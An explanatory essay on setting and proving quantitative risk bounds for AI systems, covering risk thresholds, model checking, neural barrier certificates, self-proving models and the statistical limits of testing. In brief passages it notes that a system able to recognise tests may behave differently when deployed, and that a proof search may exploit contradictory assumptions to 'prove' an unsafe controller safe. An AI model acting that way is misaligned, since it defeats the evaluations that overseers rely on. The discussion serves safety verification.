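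Putting a price on lives doesn't avoid the disagreement, because a modest-looking choice about how to weight large accidents can change the acceptable risk by a factor of almost 100. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee suggested that reactor owners should spend up to $5 million to prevent one early death. At that price, 8 billion deaths would cost $40 quadrillion, and an AI system worth $1 trillion a year would break even at an annual extinction risk of about one in 40,000. With the committee's coefficient of 1.2, each death counts about 96 times, and the break-even risk falls to one in 3.8 million. The committee intended these numbers for decisions about improving reactors, so it would be a stretch to use them for extinction.

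#### Comparing the real alternatives

The break-even risk is only an upper limit, because the alternative to deploying a system now is often to deploy a safer version later. Suppose a system would save a million lives a year for 20 years, but switching it on has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction. Counting only people alive today, it would save 20 million lives and cause 8 million expected deaths, so deploying it immediately passes the break-even test. But if another year of work would halve the risk, waiting is better, because the delay would lose a million lives and prevent four million expected deaths.

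Not deploying may also be dangerous. If deploying a certified system would remove an extinction risk r from uncertified systems, the break-even risk rises to about r + b/L. If r is one in 1,000 and b/L is one in 8,000, most of the permitted risk comes from r, so the threshold depends mainly on a guess about what other developers would do. Every developer can make the same argument, and if their systems don't displace each other, the risks add up.

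HSE points out that weighing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk, including near-certain death for a few people. HSE also believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". It therefore applies a fixed limit first and weighs costs and benefits only below it. A similar rule for AI would prevent developers from justifying a high risk with optimistic forecasts of economic growth, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

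### Letting the people at risk decide

Engineers cannot settle the value of future generations for everyone else. Ammann proposes that stakeholders deliberate over which risks are acceptable, through a process meant to work even when information about their attitudes to risk is incomplete or uncertain. Ammann judges success by whether specifications come close to what the affected publics "would endorse on reflection". The 2026 thesis does not report a threshold that any group has chosen.

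The method of combining views could matter as much as the views themselves. Suppose three groups of equal size propose yearly limits of one in 1,000, one in a million and one in a billion. The mean is about one in 3,000, the median is one in a million, and a rule requiring unanimous agreement gives one in a billion. The mean depends almost entirely on the most tolerant group, which could nearly double the result by doubling its proposed limit. The median is harder to manipulate this way, but it does not reflect how strongly the most cautious group objects.

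Under a bargaining method such as Dalrymple's, the result also depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree. The cautious group can hold out if the system would stay switched off, and the tolerant group can hold out if the developer would deploy it anyway.

It may also be hard to find out what people want, because few have a considered opinion on whether a risk should be one in a million or one in a billion. Comparisons with familiar risks could help. HSE, for example, notes that the yearly risk of death from electricity is around one in a million. But such comparisons can mislead, because electricity, as HSE also notes, saves many more lives than it takes, and no electrical accident could kill everyone.

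#### The objection from consent

Even a well-run process can't get consent from everyone an AI system puts at risk. HSE's upper limit reflects a similar concern, since it is ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers. Workers at a chemical plant are paid and can usually leave, but nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI system causes extinction. Future generations can't take part in the decision, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

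One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it would forbid nearly everything. Drivers, for example, impose small risks on pedestrians who never agreed to them. The requirement would also let one person block a system that could save many others, who haven't consented to going without it.

This is a good reply for small risks that people impose on each other and that benefit most of them. It is weaker when one company would receive much of the profit while everyone shares the danger. Ammann's standard is what people would endorse on reflection. That is a form of hypothetical consent, and a developer who wants to deploy a system will probably be too quick to assume that people would give it.

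For ordinary hazards, elected governments decide what risks are acceptable for people who haven't individually agreed to them, as British ministers did for Canvey Island. This was reasonable because the danger was local and the government answered to the people who lived there. No comparable body answers to everyone a global AI disaster would kill. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let developers choose ε themselves, though it doesn't show that ε must be zero.

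### Thresholds in AI policy

Few AI policies limit the probability of harm directly. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. For example, a company might add protections once a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of harm, for example by requiring that a model add no more than Y percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes over X dollars of damage.

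Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds because evaluators can give the model tasks. But a company that sets a capability threshold is still implicitly judging that the risk is acceptable below it and, with the safeguards, above it. A risk threshold makes that judgement explicit, but someone then has to supply X and Y and estimate what would happen without the model.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 of the code as requiring signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each such risk they identify. They also have to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions to accept a risk. A threshold can be measurable without being a probability, because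 evaluators can also measure a capability.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks relied mainly on capability thresholds and did not state a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, found in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that thresholds varied between frameworks. Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

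One reason for the lack of numbers is doubt about the precedents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions at the AI Action Summit, cites aviation's one-in-a-billion figure under the heading "Beware the analogy" and reports that participants saw difficulties in setting similar thresholds for the most advanced AI. The post doesn't explain that the figure applies to each failure condition separately, which makes flying sound about 100 times safer than the original calculation assumed.

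Dalrymple's harm formula is more specific than any of these policies because it includes a number, one in ten thousand. But he gave the formula as an example of what a specification could look like, and didn't derive the number from precedent, costs and benefits, or anyone's stated preferences.

### The case against numbers

Some critics would prefer to have no numerical threshold. One worry is false precision, since a figure such as 0.00008 looks exact even if the true risk could be ten times higher. Institutions with long experience of such figures share this worry. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and it accepts three in a billion as close enough to a threshold of one in a billion. The NRC's advisory committee wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

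The other worry is that developers will adjust their risk estimates until the system meets the threshold. Suppose a developer's best estimate of a risk is one in 1,000, calculated by multiplying five uncertain factors. If the evidence is loose enough that the developer can defend halving every factor, the developer can report a risk of one in 32,000. The system then passes a threshold of one in 10,000, even though each change looked reasonable on its own.

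People can also meet a limit by changing who bears the risk or when. HSE gives the example of an employer who regularly replaces workers so that none of them spends long near a hazard. Each worker's risk falls, but the expected number of deaths stays the same. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. ONR similarly warns inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on averaging a short period of high risk over a longer one.

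A formal proof would prevent some of this. The proof checker would reject bad arithmetic, and auditors could see every assumption. But they would still have to judge whether a transformer's failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and a developer could choose the lower figure each time there is such a choice. AI systems that help write world models could search for a favourable set of assumptions much faster than people.

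Regulators who set no numerical threshold still make a judgement about how much risk to accept. According to the NRC's history, American regulators licensed reactors for years without directly addressing the question "how safe is safe enough?" or calculating the remaining risk they were accepting. The same advisory committee that doubted risk calculations thought numerical goals would help regulators and industry make more balanced and consistent decisions.

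Choosing ε before verification, and having someone other than the developer choose it, avoids moving the standard to fit the result. A verifier can produce an upper bound without knowing ε, but officials who waited for that bound before choosing ε would be under pressure to accept whatever the developer had managed to prove.

The older industries also use more than one threshold. HSE and ONR set an upper level of risk that operators should not exceed and a much lower one below which inspectors largely leave them alone. Between the two, operators have to keep looking for reasonable improvements. If AI were regulated this way, developers would gain less from slightly adjusting a risk estimate, because getting just below the upper level wouldn't end their obligations.

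Regulators could also apply aviation's rule about single failures to the grid, requiring that no single order from the controller can black out the whole region, whatever the estimated probability of a bad order. Engineers might achieve this with independent limits on how much load the controller can move at once. They would need a model of the grid to show that the limits work, but they wouldn't need to estimate how often the controller makes mistakes.

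## Proving the bound

Once someone has chosen ε, the developers have to prove that the risk stays below it in every context. If the world model is small enough, a computer can calculate the risk directly. For larger models, it is usually easier to find a function that is never lower than the risk and that a simple program can check.

### Calculating the risk in a finite model

Probabilistic model checking is the standard way to calculate the risk when the model has a finite number of states. Suppose a district loses power only when both northern lines are down. The model then has three states: both lines working, one working, or neither. When both work, there is a 1% chance each hour that one of them fails. When only one works, there is a 2% chance each hour that it fails too and a 50% chance that a crew repairs the other.

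The program works backwards from the end of the time horizon:

| Hours left | Risk with both lines working | Risk with one line working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2.96% |
| 3 | 0.0494% | 3.43% |

Each row follows from the one above it. With two hours left and one line working, there is a 2% chance of a blackout in the next hour and a 48% chance that nothing changes, which leaves a 2% risk for the last hour. The total is 2% + 48% × 2%, or 2.96%. A full year needs 8,760 rows, which a computer can fill in almost instantly. If the engineers know only that the second line's failure rate is between 1% and 3%, the program can use the worst value in each row, and the result holds for every rate in that range.

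The difficulty is the number of states. If a grid has 300 lines and each can be working or not, the model has about 10⁹⁰ states. A temperature can take infinitely many values, so the engineers must first divide its range into cells. They limit the error this introduces, then give the simplified model to a model checker such as PRISM or Storm. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this approach. But ten quantities with 100 cells each produce 10²⁰ combinations. According to Abate, the best algorithms either take a long time to produce a small model or quickly produce a huge one.

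### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can avoid listing the states altogether. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, such as the money of a gambler whose games are all fair or worse. To use one as a certificate, the developers look for a function B that gives each state x a number, with three properties:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
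- From any state that isn't unsafe, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If B has these properties, then:

P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ B(starting state)

To see why, we can freeze the system as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. B still never rises on average, so its expected value at any later time is at most its starting value. That expected value is also at least the probability that the system has reached an unsafe state, because B is at least 1 if it has and never negative otherwise. The probability is therefore at most B's starting value, however long the system runs.

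#### A worked example

Suppose a machine's temperature moves up one degree each minute with probability q and otherwise moves down one degree. It starts at 5 degrees or below, and 20 degrees is unsafe. The context set contains every such starting temperature and every q from 0 to 0.4. Here is a certificate for all of them:

B(x) = 1.5^(x−20)

This is never negative, and it is exactly 1 at 20 degrees. One degree up multiplies B by 1.5 and one degree down divides it by 1.5, so its expected value after the next step is:

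q × 1.5 × B(x) + (1−q) × B(x)/1.5 = B(x) × (2/3 + 5q/6)

The last bracket is at most 1 whenever q is at most 0.4, so B never rises on average. At 5 degrees, B is 1.5^(−15), or about 0.23%, and lower at lower temperatures. The chance of ever reaching 20 degrees is therefore at most 0.23% in every context in the set.

This short calculation covers infinitely many contexts, including those where q changes from minute to minute, because it applies to each step separately. Even an opponent who watches the temperature and picks the worst q up to 0.4 at each step can't raise the risk above 0.23%.

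The number 1.5 comes from the edge of the context set. If we replace it with some other base b above 1, the certificate works as long as b is at most (1−q)/q, which is 1.5 when q is 0.4. A larger base would give a lower bound but would fail the check. For this simple machine we can also work out the exact risk, which is (q/(1−q))¹⁵ when q is below 0.5:

| q | Exact risk from 5 degrees | Bound from the certificate |
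|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0003% | 0.23% |
| 0.4 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.41 | 0.43% | None |
| 0.45 | 4.9% | None |
| 0.5 | 100% | None |

The bound is exact at q = 0.4 but far above the true risk at q = 0.3. The risk rises quickly outside the set. At q = 0.5, the temperature is certain to reach 20 degrees eventually, but has only about a 13% chance of doing so in the first 100 minutes. The certificate fails the check at this value because B would rise by about 8% per step on average.

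The machine would also fail our usual threshold of one in 10,000. To meet it with this certificate, the developers would have to start the machine at −3 degrees or lower, at least 23 degrees below the danger point.

A variant works for systems that can't stay safe forever, such as a grid with a small chance of an extreme surge every hour. If B may rise by up to c per step on average, the bound over N steps is B(starting state) + cN. A rise of one in a billion per hour adds about one in 114,000 to the bound over a year. Engineers often call such functions stochastic barrier functions, and software such as *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) can generate them automatically.

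### Training a neural network to be the certificate

Nobody can guess a formula like 1.5^(x−20) for a machine with hundreds of interacting parts, so researchers train neural networks to act as B. A network can represent very complicated functions, and nobody has to trust it because a separate program checks its properties after training.

In the usual procedure, as Abate describes it, researchers sample some states and train the network with a penalty for each sampled state where it breaks a condition. Even if the penalty falls to zero, the network may break a condition between the samples. For example, if it was trained only at even temperatures, its output might rise on average at 17 degrees. The researchers then look for a state where a condition fails, using a solver, which is a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas. If the solver finds 17 degrees, they add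 it to the training data and train again. If it proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

If the first controller is too dangerous to certify, the same loop can train the controller and the certificate together until the certificate is valid for the controller. But the loop is not guaranteed to finish, and the solver may take too long when the network or the model is large.

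Researchers have tried at least two ways to avoid the slow solver. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) moves the check into training. It calculates the penalty for whole sets of states instead of single points, and overestimates it where necessary, so a penalty of zero is itself a proof. Abate also mentions work that drops the solver and uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee. That should scale better, but it brings back δ, the chance that the method has produced a wrong bound.

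The first neural certificates for random systems could only establish that something would happen with probability 1, according to *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024). Later ones gave numerical bounds, including bounds on the chance of reaching a goal while avoiding danger, as in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023). The certificate in that paper is a function that starts at 1 or below, is at least λ in unsafe states, and falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal. Dividing it by λ gives a function like B, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/λ. Because the function must keep falling on average until the system reaches its goal, the certificate also rules out a controller that stays safe by doing nothing.

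The same approach already works well for checking whether a computer chip design can ever misbehave. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 194 standard verification problems. The method trains a network on random runs of each design to produce a number that never rises and that falls at certain steps. A design that broke its specification would have to go through those steps infinitely often, which is impossible if the number can't fall forever. For any time limit under five hours, the method solved on average 11% more problems than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than the academic tool ABC. These proofs involve no probabilities, but they show that a network can be a useful source of proofs even though people can't read it.

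### Combining proofs about parts

A proof about one part of a large system usually depends on assumptions about the other parts. For example, a power line stays cool only if the controller limits its load, and the controller may limit the load correctly only if the line's sensor works. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each proof therefore shows that a part's outputs meet a stated guarantee if its inputs meet stated assumptions.

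Capucci and Myers (2026), whose work ARIA funded, set out a general theory of this in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. For each part, the engineers choose a set of safe states and prove two things:

1. If the part is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
2. If the part is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

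They then check that the guarantees of all the parts, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. If they do, and every part starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe.

Suppose the proof about the line guarantees a temperature below 80°C as long as the load is at most 100 megawatts, and the proof about the controller guarantees a load of at most 100 megawatts as long as the reported temperature is below 80°C. The two proofs can be combined, even though each relies on the other, because the outputs at any moment depend only on the current states. If both parts are safe now, both guarantees hold, so both assumptions hold and both parts will be safe at the next step.

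When the guarantees are probabilistic, the parts' failure bounds add up. Suppose 50 parts each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking their guarantee while their assumptions hold. In any failure, some part breaks its guarantee first, while its assumptions still hold. The chance of any failure is therefore at most 50 in a million. Each part's bound has to cover every input its assumptions allow, because the other parts may produce the worst one.

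Žikelić and colleagues instead combined proofs for successive stages of a task. They trained a separate controller for each stage and certified it from every state in which the previous stage could end. If a robot has to cross five rooms and has at least a 99% chance of crossing each safely, it has at least a 95% chance of crossing them all safely.

Some parts, such as a car's camera software, have no formal specification. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that start from a requirement on the whole car and automatically work out what each part must guarantee. Capucci and Myers's paper is pure theory, and they leave practical tools to future work.

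### The largest systems so far

In November 2026, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) reported some of the largest neural safety certificates to date in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Each certificate covers infinitely many starting states. Here are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Simulated system | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators in the layout of a test power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
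| Oscillators that are all connected to each other | 9,000 | 9,007 | 7 minutes |
| Competing or interacting species | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 500 | 8,001 | 62 minutes |

In the traffic system, for example, the certificate proves that the density of cars never exceeds 40 on any of the 1,000 sections of road, as long as the density starts at 5 or below everywhere and the inflow stays between 0 and 7.5.

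The method is fast because all these systems are monotone, which means that increasing one quantity never reduces another later on. For example, more cars now can't lead to fewer cars on any section in the next step. To check a box of states, the researchers therefore only need to look at its lowest and highest corners. If even the lowest corner counts as dangerous, the box needs no further check. Otherwise, they simulate one step from the highest corner, and if the result is safe, so is the result from every other state in the box. Under some assumptions about the boxes, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables. For the largest system, testing every combination of just two values per variable would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ queries.

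Without such a shortcut, neural certificates scale badly. Alavi and colleagues ran two earlier methods on the model of interacting species. With two variables, the methods solved it in 48 and 86 seconds. With three, neither finished within 12 hours, while the new method took six seconds. The size of these records therefore depends on the problem's structure at least as much as on the power of neural networks. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a certificate for the larger system may be harder to find or too pessimistic to be useful.

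These systems are also deterministic once their inputs are fixed, so the certificates don't bound a probability, but they can contribute to a probabilistic guarantee. If traffic engineers could show that the chance of the inflow exceeding 7.5 over the next year is at most one in 10,000, the chance of the density exceeding 40 in that year would also be at most one in 10,000.

The researchers also assumed, without proof, that the simulator is accurate and the system is monotone. A real grid controller would have to deal with equipment that trips at a threshold. When the load on a line gets too high, the line switches itself off and its load drops to zero, so the system's behavior isn't monotone.

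### A proof with every output

Developers could require a proof with each output a system produces, instead of proving in advance that the system always behaves acceptably. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) studied this idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a checking program that the answer is right. People write the checking program by hand and prove that it works.

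One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. Its proof is two whole numbers, −1 and 1, because 12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6. The checker confirms this sum and that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no proof would exist, because every whole-number combination of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6.

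The checker rejects wrong answers on every input and from every possible model, including one trying to deceive it. But the model's ability to give a right answer and prove it is guaranteed only on average over some distribution of inputs. A small language model trained to give answers alone was right 99.8% of the time on numbers up to 10,000. After training on examples of proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. When the training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, this rose to 96%.

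For the other 4%, the user has no answer to rely on. That is harmless in a maths exercise, but a grid controller with the same success rate, issuing an order every five seconds, would fail to prove an order about every two minutes. Since 96% is an average, the controller might prove every order on calm days and very few during storms. The grid would need a backup controller for whenever a proof fails.

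A proof about the whole system avoids this problem, because it establishes before deployment that the controller will always have an acceptable order to give. But the developers then have to analyse the controller. Requiring a proof with each output works with any controller, however hard it is to understand, and continues to work after the controller is updated. Either way, a checker for a grid controller's orders needs a specification and a world model.

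Some checkers ask the model a series of random questions instead of reading a fixed proof. These checkers can make mistakes, but the guarantee limits their chance of accepting a wrong answer to some number s. Repeating the exchange independently reduces this chance, so if s is one half, 40 repetitions bring it down to about one in a trillion. But the guarantee assumes that the checker carries out every step exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers checking by a person who may make mistakes, in which case the usual guarantee no longer applies.

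### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues put these methods on a scale with ordinary tests, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
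| 4 | Searches automatically for bad inputs, using the system's responses |
| 5 | Does the same, but also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines Level 6 with a search that starts where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound that is never below the true probability of failure |
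| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. A neural certificate that has passed a solver's check is at Level 9, and the temperature example is at Level 10. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people can read the checker instead of the proof, and the checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

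The scale describes the kind of guarantee, not how tight the bound is. A verifier that returned a risk of 100% for every system would be at Level 9, since the true risk is never higher. The scale also has no separate level for bounds that hold with 99% confidence, although much of the practical work produces them.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. One of their proposals for automating this work was to train two models together, one that translates mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements and one that searches for proofs. The models would learn from whatever a proof checker accepted.

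AI systems can now find proofs that mathematicians couldn't find for decades. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This theorem says that the permanent of a matrix can't be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, and it had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

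Most safety proofs for a power grid probably need less ingenuity than that, though they may be much longer. If proofs become easy to find, developers could get a new certificate after every software update. They could also try thousands of controllers and keep the best one that has a proof. AI might also find useful structure, such as that most of a grid is monotone, with only a few exceptions. But if a controller doesn't meet the threshold in the world model, no search will find a valid proof that it does. When a search fails, the developers may not know whether the controller is unsafe or the proof is just hard to find.

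Stating the right theorem hasn't become easier in the same way. Mathematicians had agreed for more than 40 years on what VP ≠ VNP means, and the statement is short. A theorem about a power grid has to include the context set, the world model and the specification, which could run to thousands of pages of definitions that nobody has used before. Lean can check that a proof follows from these definitions, but not that the formal definition of "blackout" covers everything residents would call a blackout.

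Small mistakes in the statement being proved can make a proof worthless. Suppose one assumption in the world model is that demand never exceeds 900 megawatts, and another is that it is at least 950 on winter evenings. These assumptions contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program could then prove that any controller is safe, including one that switches everything off, and the checker would accept the proof. A powerful proof search may be especially likely to find such a shortcut, because it is the easiest way to succeed.

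AI can help catch mistakes of this kind. Developers could ask it for an example of a winter evening that satisfies every assumption at once. Here, no such evening exists. They could also ask it to prove that a deliberately bad controller is safe. If it finds a proof, something is wrong with the statement. These checks are worth running because they take little effort, but passing them doesn't show that the statement matches what people want.

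Dalrymple and colleagues' training proposal offers a partial answer to this problem in mathematics. A formal statement is probably a good translation if it helps prove the same further results as the original in ordinary language. This test is possible because mathematicians have built up a huge body of connected results. A new specification for one region's power grid has no such connections, so people would have to judge it by reading it and looking at examples of what it allows.

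## What testing can establish

A developer without a proof can run the system many times and count the failures. Real-world tests don't require a world model and can reveal problems that no modeller thought of. But the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the maximum acceptable probability of failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through N trials without a failure is:

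(1−p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If the probability p of failure on each trial were above about 3/N, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in N trials. After N trials without a failure, statisticians therefore give 3/N as the upper limit for p, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
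| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Any failures raise the limit. It is 4.7/N after one failure and 7.8/N after three.

If the threshold for a power grid is a one in 10,000 chance of failure per year, the developers would need 30,000 years of operation without a failure, such as 1,000 identical grids running for 30 years. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

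These limits apply to the average over whatever the testers sampled. ARIA's formula limits the risk in every context, so the testers would need 30,000 clean trials in each one to support it. With 1,000 contexts, that is 30 million trials, or about 99 million if all 1,000 limits have to hold together with 95% confidence. With infinitely many contexts, no number of trials is enough on its own.

### What a clean record assumes

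The trials have to come from the same distribution as the deployment. A controller that has run for 30,000 summer days without a failure may still fail in January. The trials also have to be independent. If days come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, 30,000 days provide only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit rises to one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for self-driving cars, where an assessor may doubt that one mile is independent of the next.

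A system that can recognise tests breaks the assumption that it behaves the same way in testing and in deployment.

Testers also have to recognise failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice when it shouldn't and twice fails to intervene when it should. Failing to intervene is usually more dangerous, but a log might record only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to use them cautiously.

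Some mistakes are hard to identify even with a detailed log. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulator.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. In the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that should fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. At exactly that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

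They then examined three possible shortcuts.

One approach was to extrapolate from bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

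Another was to test faster than real time, which helps with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. By the same formula, a grid controller that acts every five seconds would need about 23,000 years of testing. This is less hopeless than it was in 1993 because a developer might now rent 23,000 computers for a year, but all the tests would run in a simulated grid.

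Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But to confirm that failures are independent at this level, testers would have to wait for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

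Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a program run for t hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A program would therefore need to have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

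They also considered the argument that a program is reliable because its developers used a good method. Suppose a method has produced ten programs, and all of them met the required standard. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should give the next program an 11/12 chance of meeting the standard, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. This evidence is far too weak to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours, and the estimate assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones.

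Neither paper shows that software this reliable can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and operating a very large number of them provided the evidence. Developers of a system that could cause a catastrophe need to know how reliable it is before deployment, so they can't rely on evidence from millions of copies in use.

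### Adding prior evidence

A test is rarely the only evidence about a system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far earlier evidence can reduce the mileage a self-driving fleet needs. Its benchmark is the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

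Zhao and colleagues instead start with a belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and they use whichever gives the least favourable result. Here, that distribution puts 90% on cars that are exactly 100 times as safe and 10% on cars that are very slightly worse than people. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at nine to one. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of:

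e^((p−ε)n)

In this formula, p is the human death rate and ε is the death rate for cars 100 times as safe. For 95% confidence, the odds have to increase by a factor of 2.1 to reach 19 to one, which takes 69 million miles of driving.

If the initial confidence is only 10%, the odds start at one to nine and have to grow by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the rule of three requires. The rule of three gives the chance of such a clean record if the cars are worse than the limit, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the cars meet the limit. That probability is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends on the initial belief.

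The reduction in testing time is too small to make it feasible to test the claims that Butler and Finelli considered infeasible. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 billion hours, and they want to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion. By the same formula, they still need about 750 million hours without a failure. No amount of testing would support a limit stricter than one in 100 billion, because their initial belief is consistent with a failure rate only just below that.

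Most of the confidence therefore has to come from sources other than testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For other systems, a formal proof could provide most of the confidence, with tests as an additional check.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate and thought their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the program that checks each answer could be trusted. They also said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible, and denied having set a fixed number.

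### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest test records of any AI system that controls a machine. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

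The data are easily sufficient for ordinary injuries. The cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. With about 180 crashes, the 95% upper limit on the cars' rate is about 0.76. For serious injuries, the published percentages imply only about three crashes. The upper limit is then 7.8 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo collected and analysed these data itself, but IIHS's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

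Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report them separately. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09 that Zhao and colleagues used. With one death, it would take about 435 million miles to bring the upper limit down to the national rate.

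Dividing the data makes the evidence weaker. In three cities, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The rule of three gives these limits per million miles:

| City | Miles driven | Upper limit for Waymo | Human rate |
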